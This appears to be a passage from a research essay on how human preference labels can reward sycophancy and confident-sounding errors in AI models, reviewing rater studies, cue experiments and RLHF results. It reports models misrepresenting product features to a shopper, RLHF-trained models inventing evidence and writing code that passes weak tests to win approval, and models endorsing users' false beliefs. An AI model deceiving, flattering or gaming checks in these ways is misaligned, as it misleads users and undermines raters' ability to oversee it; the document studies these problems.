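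These results fit the model, but they don't show that feedback kept the forecasters honest, because nobody observed the same editors making predictions that no one could check. Studies of company earnings forecasts come closer to showing this, because some of those forecasts are easier to check than others. Analysts' forecasts are more optimistic for companies with volatile earnings, where an error is harder to detect, and some studies find that they become less biased as the announcement approaches. But Terence Lim, whose data show the pattern for volatile companies, thinks the optimism comes from analysts flattering companies to get access to private information.

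### From newspapers to preference labels

A rater usually sees two texts and has no reason to track which model wrote them, so neither model can build a reputation with her. The inference behind the slant can still operate within a single comparison. If she tries to judge which answer comes from the better-informed source, her prior belief is evidence for the answer that agrees with her.

A check may not settle which answer is right, though. In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, Hörner and Onuchic (2026) model a judge who must choose between two chatbots. The true answer is a point on a scale from −1 to 1. One chatbot has access to it, and the other has no information about it. The judge has a rough estimate of the truth and can rule out any answer more than ε away from it. She picks the remaining answer if only one is left. If both remain, they are equally likely to be right in the model's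 simplest case.

How the judge breaks those ties matters. If she tosses a coin, the ignorant chatbot does best by giving answers near the middle of the scale, which she is less likely to rule out. If she leans by the right amount towards the more extreme answer, this advantage disappears, so the informed chatbot does best by telling the truth and the ignorant one spreads its guesses over the whole scale. She then picks the ignorant chatbot with probability ½(ε − ε²/3), which is one third when ε is 1 and about 5% when ε is 0.1. Better knowledge helps her here by letting her rule out more wrong answers, so it works as a form of checking.

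This is the best outcome the judge can achieve, and it depends on her giving extra credit to surprising answers she cannot fault. The raters Sharma and colleagues studied tended instead to favour answers that matched the user's beliefs. Even with an ideal judge, the ignorant chatbot may shift towards safer answers if some truths are more common than others or if she trusts one chatbot more from the start.

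A newspaper's reputation can suffer even if the truth comes out weeks after a story, but a rater's label is normally final once she submits it. Only what she learns before then can affect the label, so the counterpart of μ is the checking probability, v. A developer could raise v by waiting for the outcome before asking for a label.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried a version of this with shoppers simulated by a language model. A chatbot that could see the features and prices of three products advised a shopper who could not see the features. The researchers scored a purchase at −1 if the product lacked what the shopper needed, and buying nothing at 0. When shoppers rated the advice straight after the conversation, training raised their satisfaction, but the real value of their choices fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot falsely told a shopper who wanted an 8K television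 that two of the models had that resolution. When shoppers rated the advice after seeing a simulation of how the purchase turned out, satisfaction and real value rose together. A study with human participants also found better outcomes and higher satisfaction with this approach.

This experiment supports the general claim that checking before labeling changes what training rewards. It does not measure agreement bias, because the fault was false optimism and the shoppers did not begin with a mistaken belief for the chatbot to endorse.

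A newspaper in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model works out what its readers will think. An assistant doesn't need to, because training makes winning kinds of answer more common, whatever the reason they won. This may remove one of the limits on slant. Readers in the model know that normal newspapers slant, and they discount agreement accordingly, which is why misreporting stops at 23% in the example. Raters who take each answer at face value don't apply that discount, so if the endorsing answer wins most of their labels, harder optimisation will keep making it more common.

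Suppose raters who have not checked have probability a of picking the answer that endorses a false belief over the one that corrects it. The correcting answer wins most labels once v, the share of labels that are checked, exceeds 1 − 1/(2a). This threshold is about 17% if a is 0.6 and about 44% if a is 0.9. Training pushes towards the correction when v is above the threshold and towards the error when it is below.

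All of this assumes that people reward agreement, and the evidence from users is mixed. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants said they were 13% more likely to use a model again for similar questions after talking to a sycophantic version. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found something closer to the opposite. The study gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest or how much money to share, and let some of them consult a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's initial leaning. For a version instructed to be more sycophantic, the gap was 59 points, and participants found that version less useful and less enjoyable. They were also somewhat less willing to use it again, though the evidence for that was weaker.

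The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, so people may like some agreement but not unlimited agreement. The participants also had money at stake in their decisions, which may have made them more interested in useful advice. Neither experiment had people choose between an endorsing answer and a correcting one, so neither shows how they would have labelled such a pair.

### From proofs to health advice

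How much pressure to agree remains should depend on how easily raters can check the answer, which varies widely across AI answers. Some of the easiest answers to check are in mathematics. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. It held that if a certain determinant built from a map's derivatives is a nonzero constant, then another polynomial map can reverse the original. In July 2026, work with Anthropic's model Claude Fable led to a counterexample in three variables.

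The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), calls checking the counterexample "an extremely quick verification", although a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. Anyone who can handle fractions can confirm that the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, so the map has no inverse. Confirming that its Jacobian determinant is always −2 takes some calculus or a computer algebra program. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, also verified the example with Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof. A rater who had always believed the conjecture would not need to rely on that belief once she had done the calculation.

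Other kinds of answer take longer to settle, or never settle at all for the person who asked:

| Kind of answer | What would settle it | When a rater could know |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Running a proof checker | Once the program finishes |
| Computer code | Running unit tests | Usually within minutes |
| Claim about sugar and behaviour | Reading the trials | Within minutes or hours |
| Advice on what to buy | Using the product | After days or weeks |
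| Forecast of a company's earnings | The company's announcement | After weeks or months |
| Long-term health advice | Following many people for years | Often never, for one person |

Even near the top of the table, a check covers only part of what the rater wants to know. Unit tests run code only on chosen inputs, so code can pass them all and still fail on an input nobody tried. A proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the question.

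Health advice is hard to check even with hindsight. A man who changes his diet at 40 and has no heart attack by 70 can't tell whether the diet protected him, because he doesn't know what would have happened without it. A rater has to rely on studies of other people, and judging those takes training. She may be able to confirm in a minute that a cited study exists but have no way to tell whether the advice suits the person who asked.

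Developers can now use programs instead of raters to score many of the answers near the top of the table. As they do this more, a larger share of the remaining rater labels will come from tasks on which raters can check very little.

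## What raters go by when they cannot check: confidence, fluency and length

A rater who can't tell which answer is right still has to submit a label. For example, a lay rater with no training in contract law and no opinion on the clause in question might have three minutes to compare two explanations of a commercial lease. If one says flatly that the tenant pays for roof repairs and the other begins "this may depend on", she might pick the first because it sounds more knowledgeable.

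### Replacing a hard question with an easy one

A rater comparing two answers to a legal question has to choose the better one, which mainly means the correct one. She can't work out which is correct in three minutes, but she can tell which sounds more confident, and in her experience people who sound confident usually know more. So she picks the more confident answer and submits that choice as her judgement of quality.

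How often this works depends on how closely the cue goes with truth. Let h be the share of correct answers that sound confident, and f the share of wrong answers that do. If only one answer in a pair sounds confident, she picks it. If both do, or neither does, she tosses a coin. Provided the tone of one answer doesn't depend on the tone of the other, her label is correct with probability

P(correct) = 1/2 + (h − f)/2

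Suppose a rater compares a correct answer with a wrong one, picks the one that sounds confident, and tosses a coin if both or neither do. If 70% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones sound confident, she is right 60% of the time, compared with 50% if she tossed a coin for every pair. Confidence doesn't help her if wrong answers sound confident as often as correct ones, and she would do better to ignore it if they sound confident more often. The same reasoning applies to length, polish, citations or anything else she can see at a glance.

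### Confident advisers

Psychologists call the habit of trusting confident people the confidence heuristic. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers, who estimated how likely stocks were to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, meaning the stated probabilities roughly matched how often the stocks rose, and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. In the third, confidence also affected how many correct judgements the students thought an adviser had made.

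This preference depends heavily on whether people find out who was right. In the second study in *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013), 377 people guessed the weights of five strangers from head-and-shoulders photographs and could win a prize for accuracy. After each guess, they saw an adviser's estimate and could revise their own. Some advisers claimed to be very confident and others much less so. Each adviser was either right or wrong all five times.

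The researchers measured persuasion by how far people moved from their first guess towards the adviser's estimate. When people learned after each photograph whether the adviser had been right, accurate advisers moved them 82% of the way and inaccurate ones 53%, while confidence made no significant difference. Without feedback, confident advisers moved them 93% of the way and unconfident ones 60%, whether or not the advice was right.

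A third group could buy feedback on the next photograph for one lottery ticket. They bought it about 32% of the time when the adviser was unconfident, but 13% when the adviser was confident. A confident tone therefore lowers the checking probability, v, as well as swaying people who don't check. If raters behave the same way, they are least likely to catch the errors an assistant states most firmly.

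Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers regard moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation is highly certain. A developer might therefore benefit from recruiting reflective raters, even ones with no special knowledge of the subject.

### Text that is easy to read

Processing fluency is how easily a person takes in or thinks about something. *Illusory implications* explains that people tend to judge things more favourably when thinking about them feels easy, and that they also tend to be more likely to believe a statement when it feels easy to think about.

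In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) asked 229 undergraduates to judge whether 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" were true. The statements appeared on a white screen in different colours, which had no bearing on the facts. Students judged statements true more often when the text was in a highly visible colour, such as blue or red, than in a fainter one, such as yellow. The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations. Repeating a statement, which also makes it easier to process, has a larger effect of about 0.49.

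### Who relies on cues most

Dual-process theories of persuasion predict when people will rely on such cues. Chaiken (1980) distinguished systematic processing, in which people work through a message's arguments, from heuristic processing, in which they make little effort and use more accessible information, such as the source's identity. Working through arguments takes both ability and motivation, so people who lack either should rely more on cues.

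Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, tested the part about ability. They first asked 120 students to list facts they believed about preserving the environment and things they had done about it. A week or two later, each student read an interview arguing against preservation. The interview contained three strong or three weak arguments and came in a long or a short version. The long versions used about twice as many words to give essentially the same information.

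Students who had listed little moved about 1.5 points further on a 15-point scale after a long message than after a short one. Strong arguments persuaded them no more than weak ones. Among students who had listed a lot, length made a difference of only 0.1 points, but strong arguments moved them 1.1 points further than weak ones. The theory predicts this pattern, but the difference between the groups in the effect of length was not statistically significant, so the evidence that length mattered more to less informed students is weak.

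Motivation has a similar effect. According to *Central and Peripheral Routes*, people give more weight to the quality of the arguments when they feel involved in a decision, and more weight to cues such as who endorses a product when they feel less involved. A rater who is paid per pair to compare answers to a stranger's question has little personal reason to choose correctly.

But effort doesn't always remove the influence of cues. In *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* (1994), people given an important task and an ambiguous message were still swayed by the source's credibility, partly because it affected how they judged the arguments. A conscientious rater may likewise read an unclear answer more charitably because it sounds authoritative.

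Knowing less about a subject doesn't make every cue more persuasive, either. Ozubko and Fugelsang (2011) cite an experiment in which repeating statements did not make them seem truer in fields participants said they knew nothing about. Some cues may work only on people who are at least slightly familiar with the subject.

### Factual errors in an assertive tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how tone affects people's judgments of language model answers. They collected 1,500 answers from five models, which summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and gave how-to advice. For some answers, they gave the model a hidden instruction to write cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if very knowledgeable. Other instructions were to use simple language, as if to a child, or complex, technical language.

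One group of crowdworkers marked errors, another rated overall quality from 1 to 5, and a third rated how assertive and complex the answers were. The researchers then carefully annotated 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the share of answers that each group marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Style requested | Crowdworkers | Researchers | Crowdworkers' rate as a share of the researchers' |
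|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

The researchers found about twice as many errors in the assertive answers as in the cautious ones, but crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers. Complexity had little effect on how many errors the crowdworkers reported.

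The crowdworkers could have looked facts up on Google or Wikipedia, as their instructions told them to. But they were paid 60 pence per pair of answers and had to look for seven kinds of error in each answer. The median pay across the experiments was over £13 an hour, which suggests that they spent less than three minutes on a typical pair.

The researchers' figures are rough. They had 300 answers, or about 60 for each style, so each of their error rates rests on about 6 to 15 errors. They also acknowledged that their annotations were not strictly unbiased. The instructions affected length as well as tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. These problems make the exact ratios uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 9% and 57%.

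Assertiveness ratings correlated with quality scores at 0.68. This doesn't show that tone raised the scores, because better answers may also seem more assertive. In a separate set of 900 answers, a factual error lowered the quality score much less than a refusal did. Crowdworkers who went through the list of errors before scoring gave scores that tracked those errors more closely. A checklist is therefore an easy way to make raters think about accuracy, though it can't help with errors they miss because of an assertive tone.

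### Length, citations and formatting

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which people read a model's answer to a question and estimated the probability that it was correct. For 179 participants, the researchers varied the length of the explanation and how sure it sounded. Participants gave higher estimates when the wording was surer, and also when the explanation was longer.

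The extra length did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. With long explanations, they gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one 54% of the time, compared with 57% when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Guessing would give 50%.

People who thought they knew more about a topic were no better at this than the others. But the researchers did not test their knowledge, and few participants seem to have had much. Participants accepted the model's answer in 82% of multiple-choice responses, and when they changed it they were right only a third of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence about real experts.

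Citations give readers a way to check an answer, but *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found that they raised trust even when they were random, although relevant ones raised it more. In the study, 303 people put their own questions to a chatbot and rated how far they trusted the replies, which had no citations, one or five. For some participants, the links were random ones taken from other people's questions. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

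Participants inspected the citations for only 9.8% of the replies that had any, so for the rest the citations were only a surface cue. Participants reported less trust in the replies whose citations they had inspected, perhaps because of what they found or because they checked replies they already doubted.

On *Search Arena* (2025), where users compare AI systems that search the web, answers with more citations tended to win. People who know the field may treat citations differently. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons by researchers who could open the cited sources. An increase of one standard deviation in an answer's citation count relative to its rival's lowered its chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while the same increase in the relative variety of its sources raised it by 1.8 points. Length had no significant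 effect.

This contrast fits the idea that cues influence raters less when they know the subject and can check the answers. But the two groups also judged different answers to different kinds of question, so expertise may not be the reason. A better test would show the same cited answers to researchers and lay people, and let only half of each group open the sources.

Surface features are also hard to separate from one another. In votes on Compar:IA, a French website for comparing chatbots, *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) found that accounting for length and language reduced the estimated advantage of formatting from 20.4% to 11.0%. Longer answers tend to contain more formatting, so part of the apparent preference for formatting was a preference for length. Preferring longer answers need not be a bias, since they may be more complete.

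Replacing human raters with AI judges doesn't reliably remove these preferences. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), the judge GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 points more than people did, while Qwen2.5-7B favoured them by 1.9 points less. On average the judges also favoured the answer that came first, even when asked which was more truthful. Hou and colleagues' AI judges could not open the cited sources, and two of the four strongly preferred longer answers.

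### Is agreement one more cue?

A rater with no view of her own may take agreement with the user as a sign that an answer is correct, just as she may take a confident tone. The user might well know something about the subject, so an answer that agrees with him has some support. Raters who do have a view may be influenced by whether the answer fits it. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* lists fit with existing beliefs, a statement's wording and the credibility of its source among the influences on judged truth.

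An answer that agrees with a claim in the prompt may also feel fluent, because it repeats what the rater has just read. Repetition also makes statements seem truer. This advantage could be slight, because an answer that corrects the claim usually has to repeat it too.

These raters may instead favour endorsing answers because of how they are written, without caring about agreement itself. An assistant can endorse a claim in one firm sentence, but a careful correction often has to mention exceptions and gaps in the evidence. Raters who went only by tone would then favour endorsing answers, and their labels would look like agreement bias.

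Suppose endorsing answers win 70% of labels when they sound confident and the corrections sound hesitant. Agreement alone, tone alone, or equal contributions from both could explain this. The table shows what each explanation predicts for other pairs, assuming the two effects add on the log-odds scale. Each figure is the share of labels the endorsing answer wins.

| Endorsing answer | Correcting answer | Only agreement matters | Both matter equally | Only tone matters |
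|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Hesitant | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Same tone | Same tone | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| Hesitant | Confident | 70% | 50% | 30% |

Raters comparing a confident correction with a hesitant endorsement would choose the endorsement 70% of the time if they favor agreement, but 30% of the time if they favor confidence. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter could write each answer in both tones and ask raters to compare all four pairings of correction and endorsement.

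What a developer should do depends on whether raters respond only to tone or also to agreement. If only tone matters, raters would prefer corrections that were written more firmly. A reward model fitted to the original labels would have learned to reward confidence, which could favour errors of any kind, including ones that contradict the user. If agreement matters too, firmer corrections will win more labels, but they will still be at a disadvantage because they disagree with the user. Making corrections sound surer than the evidence allows would also mislead the user.

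The students in Wood and colleagues' experiment strongly favoured preserving the environment, yet the less informed ones found a longer case against it more persuasive than a shorter one. Length can therefore help a text even when its readers disagree with it, which counts against the idea that agreement always decides how they judge it. The experiment doesn't rule out a separate preference for agreement, because every student read a message they disagreed with.

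The effects of different cues may not add up as simply as the table implies. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* describes earlier work in which repetition and advice had additive effects on judged truth. In its own first experiment, however, people relied on the source's credibility and ignored pictures that should have made the statements easier to process. If one cue can override another, a strong tone might hide a preference for agreement that shows up when answers are equally strong in tone.

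### When a cue stops tracking the truth

The best argument for using cues is that they often carry real information. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compared texts written to different levels of quality. Picking the longer text would have identified the one intended to be better in 99.3% of pairs, while human preferences matched the intended order in only 66.9%. When the researchers reversed the link between length and intended quality and asked some of the same people to judge again, they could not tell from the results whether people were biased towards length or responding to quality.

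Confident wording can also be informative. In the models that Steyvers and colleagues studied, internal confidence predicted fairly well whether an answer was right, but the models' normal explanations did not convey it. The researchers selected responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, with "I am not sure" when it was low and "I am sure" when it was high. With these responses, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

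Training can destroy this information by rewarding the cue itself. Return to the example in which 70% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones sound confident, and suppose that the starting model is right half the time. Raters go by tone, so the reward model gives confident answers a higher score. In the idealised training of Shapira and colleagues, a higher score multiplies the odds of confident wording by the same factor for right and wrong answers. If the factor is 20, the results are:

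| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers that sound confident | 70% | 98% |
| Wrong answers that sound confident | 50% | 95% |
| Answers that are correct | 50% | 58% |
| Correct labels from a rater who goes by tone | 60% | 51% |

The assistant improves at first, because confident answers were more often correct to begin with. But optimising harder for tone could never raise its accuracy above 58.3%. Almost all its remaining errors now sound confident, and new labels from raters who judge by tone are hardly better than chance.

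Training on human preferences may make models sound more assertive. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which was trained with reinforcement learning on a large set of human preferences, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers got similar quality scores. They called this evidence preliminary because the models differed in many other ways.

Reward models can make the problem worse by relying on a cue more than the raters did. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* examined 2,500 human comparisons used to train reward models. When only one answer used list-style formatting, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. The researchers then rewrote other answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, structure or jargon, keeping the rest as similar as they could. On average, these features correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) but positively with those of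 a strong reward model (0.36).

The reward models' disagreement with human majorities fell from 39.4% to 32.5% when they were trained on extra pairs in which the exaggerated answer lost. A developer can also test a reward model on questions with known answers. To test for length bias, *One Bias After Another* (2026) pads correct answers to school maths problems without changing their result and compares their scores with those of wrong answers. Length should make no difference to the score when correctness stays the same. Few questions outside maths and code allow such a clean test, because padding may change what an answer claims.

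People can also learn to distrust fluency. *Reversing the Truth Effect* proposes that people take fluency as a sign of truth because the two usually go together in daily life. After a learning phase in which fluent statements tended to be false, its participants began to judge fluent statements as less true. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) found this harder to achieve when the fluency came from repetition than when it came from colour contrast.

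This kind of learning requires feedback, which raters don't get if they just submit a label and move on. Developers could provide it by including some pairs with known answers and telling raters afterwards which ones they got wrong. Those pairs would need to include wrong answers that sound confident and correct answers that sound hesitant, or the feedback would only strengthen the habit of trusting confidence.

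## Experiments on raters for whom checking was hard

In one of the first experiments on raters who could not check AI answers, Sharma and colleagues asked people to choose between a persuasive falsehood and a correction.

### 266 misconceptions and no fact-checking

The researchers collected 266 misconceptions. About 75 came from TruthfulQA, a set of test questions about common false beliefs, and about 50 from *Maintenance Phase*, a podcast that debunks health and wellness claims. GPT-4 generated the rest, which one researcher verified using GPT-4 and web searches. In each prompt, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment.

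A version of Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrote both answers. For the correction, the researchers simply asked it to refute the belief. For the agreeing answer, they told it to deceive people with subtle, convincing arguments, generated 4,096 attempts and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They wanted the agreeing answers to resemble what a highly capable but sycophantic assistant might write.

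Five crowdworkers compared each pair, giving 1,330 labels. The researchers expected the labels to be more reliable because none of the raters was the user who held the belief. They asked the raters which answer was better and told them not to check facts elsewhere.

Raters usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. Sharma and colleagues conclude that sycophancy may be difficult to eliminate with feedback from non-experts alone. They mention remedies such as pooling more raters' preferences and helping raters judge.

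They also scored the answers with the reward model used to train Claude 2, which had learned partly from human labels. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the agreeing answer above the detailed correction 45% of the time. Across all misconceptions, it scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right", 95% of the time. An assistant trained with this reward model would therefore rarely score higher by correcting users without explaining why they were wrong.

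In a further test, the researchers used the reward model to pick the best of 4,096 answers from an assistant told to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the reward model's picks were still sycophantic. A perfect judge would have reduced that to about 25%, the share of misconceptions for which the assistant produced no truthful answer.

### What made a misconception hard

The researchers asked Claude 2 whether each misconception was true and used the probability it gave to "true" as the measure of difficulty. They sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of about 33 each. The easiest level included the claim that organs work independently of each other, and the hardest included the claim that the product of two irrational numbers is always irrational. Claude 2 gave 76% of the misconceptions less than a 1% chance of being true, and these filled about six of the eight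 levels.

These levels are a poor guide to how many people believe a claim. In Macdonald and colleagues' survey, 93% of the public accepted the myth about preferred learning styles and 59% accepted the one about sugar, but Claude 2's answers put a similar claim about learning styles at level 3 and one about sugar at level 6. Sharma and colleagues argue that the scale partly reflects human difficulty because people did worse at higher levels, but that is the same result the scale is supposed to explain.

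Some of the "misconceptions" may also be true, as the researchers acknowledge. The hardest level includes the claim that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease, which an informed person might partly defend. Any such claims would tend to fall in the harder levels, because Claude 2 would rate them more likely to be true. If five of the 33 claims in a level were true and raters picked the accurate answer 80% of the time for every claim, the experiment would count 29% of that level's labels as errors instead of 20%.

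Even if the decline is real, both views of rater accuracy predict it. Fewer raters may have known the truth about the harder claims, so more raters followed a false belief. Or the arguments for those claims may have been more persuasive and misled even raters who had started out right. The researchers reported each crowdworker's accuracy but did not record what the crowdworkers believed before reading the answers, and had no expert group for comparison.

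The experiment does not measure agreement bias either, because the user stated the misconception in every prompt. Raters might have chosen the false answer just as often if the user had asked a neutral question. The experiment does show that people whose own beliefs were not recorded, and who could not check the answers, sometimes prefer a well-argued falsehood to a correction.

### Three minutes to check a long story

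In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied whether training itself makes wrong answers harder to catch. They compared a model's answers to two tasks before and after training. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

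The researchers hired 45 people to judge the reading answers, then removed those with very low accuracy, especially any who simply agreed with the model. The remaining 35 were mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. Each judge could read the passage but had only three minutes. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, which would take most adults about 15 minutes to read. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

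The researchers trained the reading model in two separate runs, one with a reward model fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments and the other with a reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgements to fit a reward model. People in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available. Passing these tests correlated more strongly with people's judgements (0.59) than the program's actual correctness did (0.49).

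Training hardly changed how often the model was right, but people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of its answers afterwards. The table shows how often people approved answers to questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, and how often their judgements were mistaken across all answers.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after | Mistaken judgements, before | Mistaken judgements, after |
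|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

In the first row, people ended up doing worse than chance. Carelessness doesn't explain this, because the reading judges used their full three minutes before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

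Judges found the trained model's invented evidence more convincing, and its arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less often. Its faulty programs were harder to read, so the programmers relied more on tests. One such program passed all four tests that a programmer wrote for it, and the programmer was certain it was correct, but it passed only 27% of the full set.

Checking effort is therefore a poor measure of the checking probability, v, which includes only checks that establish the right answer. If training rewards programs that pass the kinds of tests people usually write, v can fall even as people test more. People may also trust a wrong answer more after testing it.

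For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained the models with rewards for correct answers. Accuracy improved, and the share of wrong answers that people approved rose much less than with the flawed rewards.

### What the reward model could not see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code behind these results and found serious problems with the reading task. During training, the code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. When they used GPT-4o to assess the shortened stories, it classified about 88% as lacking enough information to answer the questions. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the argument it was scoring, not the story, so it could not check whether a quotation was real.

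Training can make a model in this position more convincing but not more accurate. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, each of their models came to choose the same option, A or B, almost every time and argue for it.

They then gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. This required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts. They also asked the model to reason before answering. Accuracy rose above 70%, compared with about 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the other changes but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full story accounts for most of the improvement. But even with the shortened stories, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the new model or the new prompts must also have made a difference.

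The replication covered only the version trained with Chatbot Arena votes, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human judges. They found that the code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task, but said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had designed the flaws in the reward model deliberately. They left out the story to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article, and shortening text is common in training software. They added that they had never instructed the model to deceive anyone or rewarded it directly for doing so. They accepted that people could disagree about the line between intended and unintended deception.

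The critique weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models more misleading, because a developer who wanted accurate answers about a story would normally let the model read it. But the human judges did have the story, and they approved more of the wrong answers after the model was trained. That result is still evidence of what people accept when they have too little time to check, whatever led the model to write misleading arguments.

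The replication also gives some support to the view that checking matters most. Training with a reward model that lacked the story, and so resembled a rater who cannot check, did not improve accuracy. The same general approach produced a large gain when the reward model had the story. However, Chandna and colleagues also restored the story to the model being trained, so they cannot say how much of the gain came from better judging and how much came from that model being able to find the answer.

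Neither version tests belief-matching or agreement bias, because the judges were unlikely to have a prior belief about what happened in an unfamiliar story, and no user had stated one.

### When people rate advice on their own decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with a more sycophantic one. Each participant worked through ten of 30 decision tasks. Some had a correct answer, such as estimating a tax bill, and others depended on values or tastes, such as how much money to give a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or decided alone. They rated any advice they received.

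The ordinary chatbot mostly gave arguments for the participant's side, yet it moved people away from their initial leaning. Without a chatbot, the final choices of people who initially leaned in opposite directions differed by about one standard deviation. Talking to the ordinary chatbot reduced that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. The effect did not differ significantly between objective and subjective tasks, or between complex and simple ones. In the objective tasks, people's errors also shrank by 0.12 standard deviations.

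Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% predicted the opposite, that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further in the direction they were already leaning. One explanation for the actual result is that even one-sided advice includes some points on the other side. Someone who is leaning towards a risky investment has probably thought less about the reasons to avoid it, so a single mention of those reasons may influence them more than another argument in favour.

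Agreement still had an effect. The more sycophantic chatbot cancelled most of the movement that the ordinary chatbot produced, leaving people's choices about as far apart as if they had not talked to a chatbot.

Participants slightly disliked the extra agreement. On a five-point scale, they rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment. The choice of model made a larger difference, as GPT-5.2 scored 0.18 points higher for usefulness than the older GPT-4o.

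These participants were both users and raters, and Shapira and colleagues suspect that this combination rewards agreement the most. If people always preferred more agreement with their own views, the more sycophantic chatbot should have had higher ratings. But the experiment didn't include a chatbot that agreed with people less than the ordinary one did.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) assigned 200 people to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of four versions of the same model. One version had no special instructions, two were told to be more agreeable, and one was told to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful.

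In a separate test in which a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up right 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary version and 9% for the most sycophantic one. But people in the discussions rated it lower than the ordinary version, by 0.78 points out of five for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. The two sycophantic versions did no better than the ordinary one on any of these ratings.

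Both studies' results would make sense if people dislike getting less agreement than they are used to but gain little from getting more. This could also explain the preference for sycophancy in Cheng (2026), the journal version of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. As Conlon and Schwardmann point out, that study compared sycophantic AI with an assistant designed to avoid sycophancy, not with an ordinary one.

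For labels on mixed pairs, the penalty for disagreeing matters more than the lack of reward for extra flattery. Naveed and Fain can't tell how large that penalty would be for a factual correction, because their policy questions had no correct answers and participants never saw how the versions performed on factual questions. The instructions also changed the model's tone, so people may have objected more to how it disagreed than to the disagreement itself.

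### Changing checking or expertise without changing the answers

A direct test of the two views would give the same pairs of answers to people who differ only in what they know or in whether they can check the answers. No published experiment appears to do this. Sharma and colleagues kept the answers fixed but did not let anyone check them. Wen and colleagues changed the answers and kept the time limits the same, and they list the lack of judges with different levels of ability as a limitation of their study.

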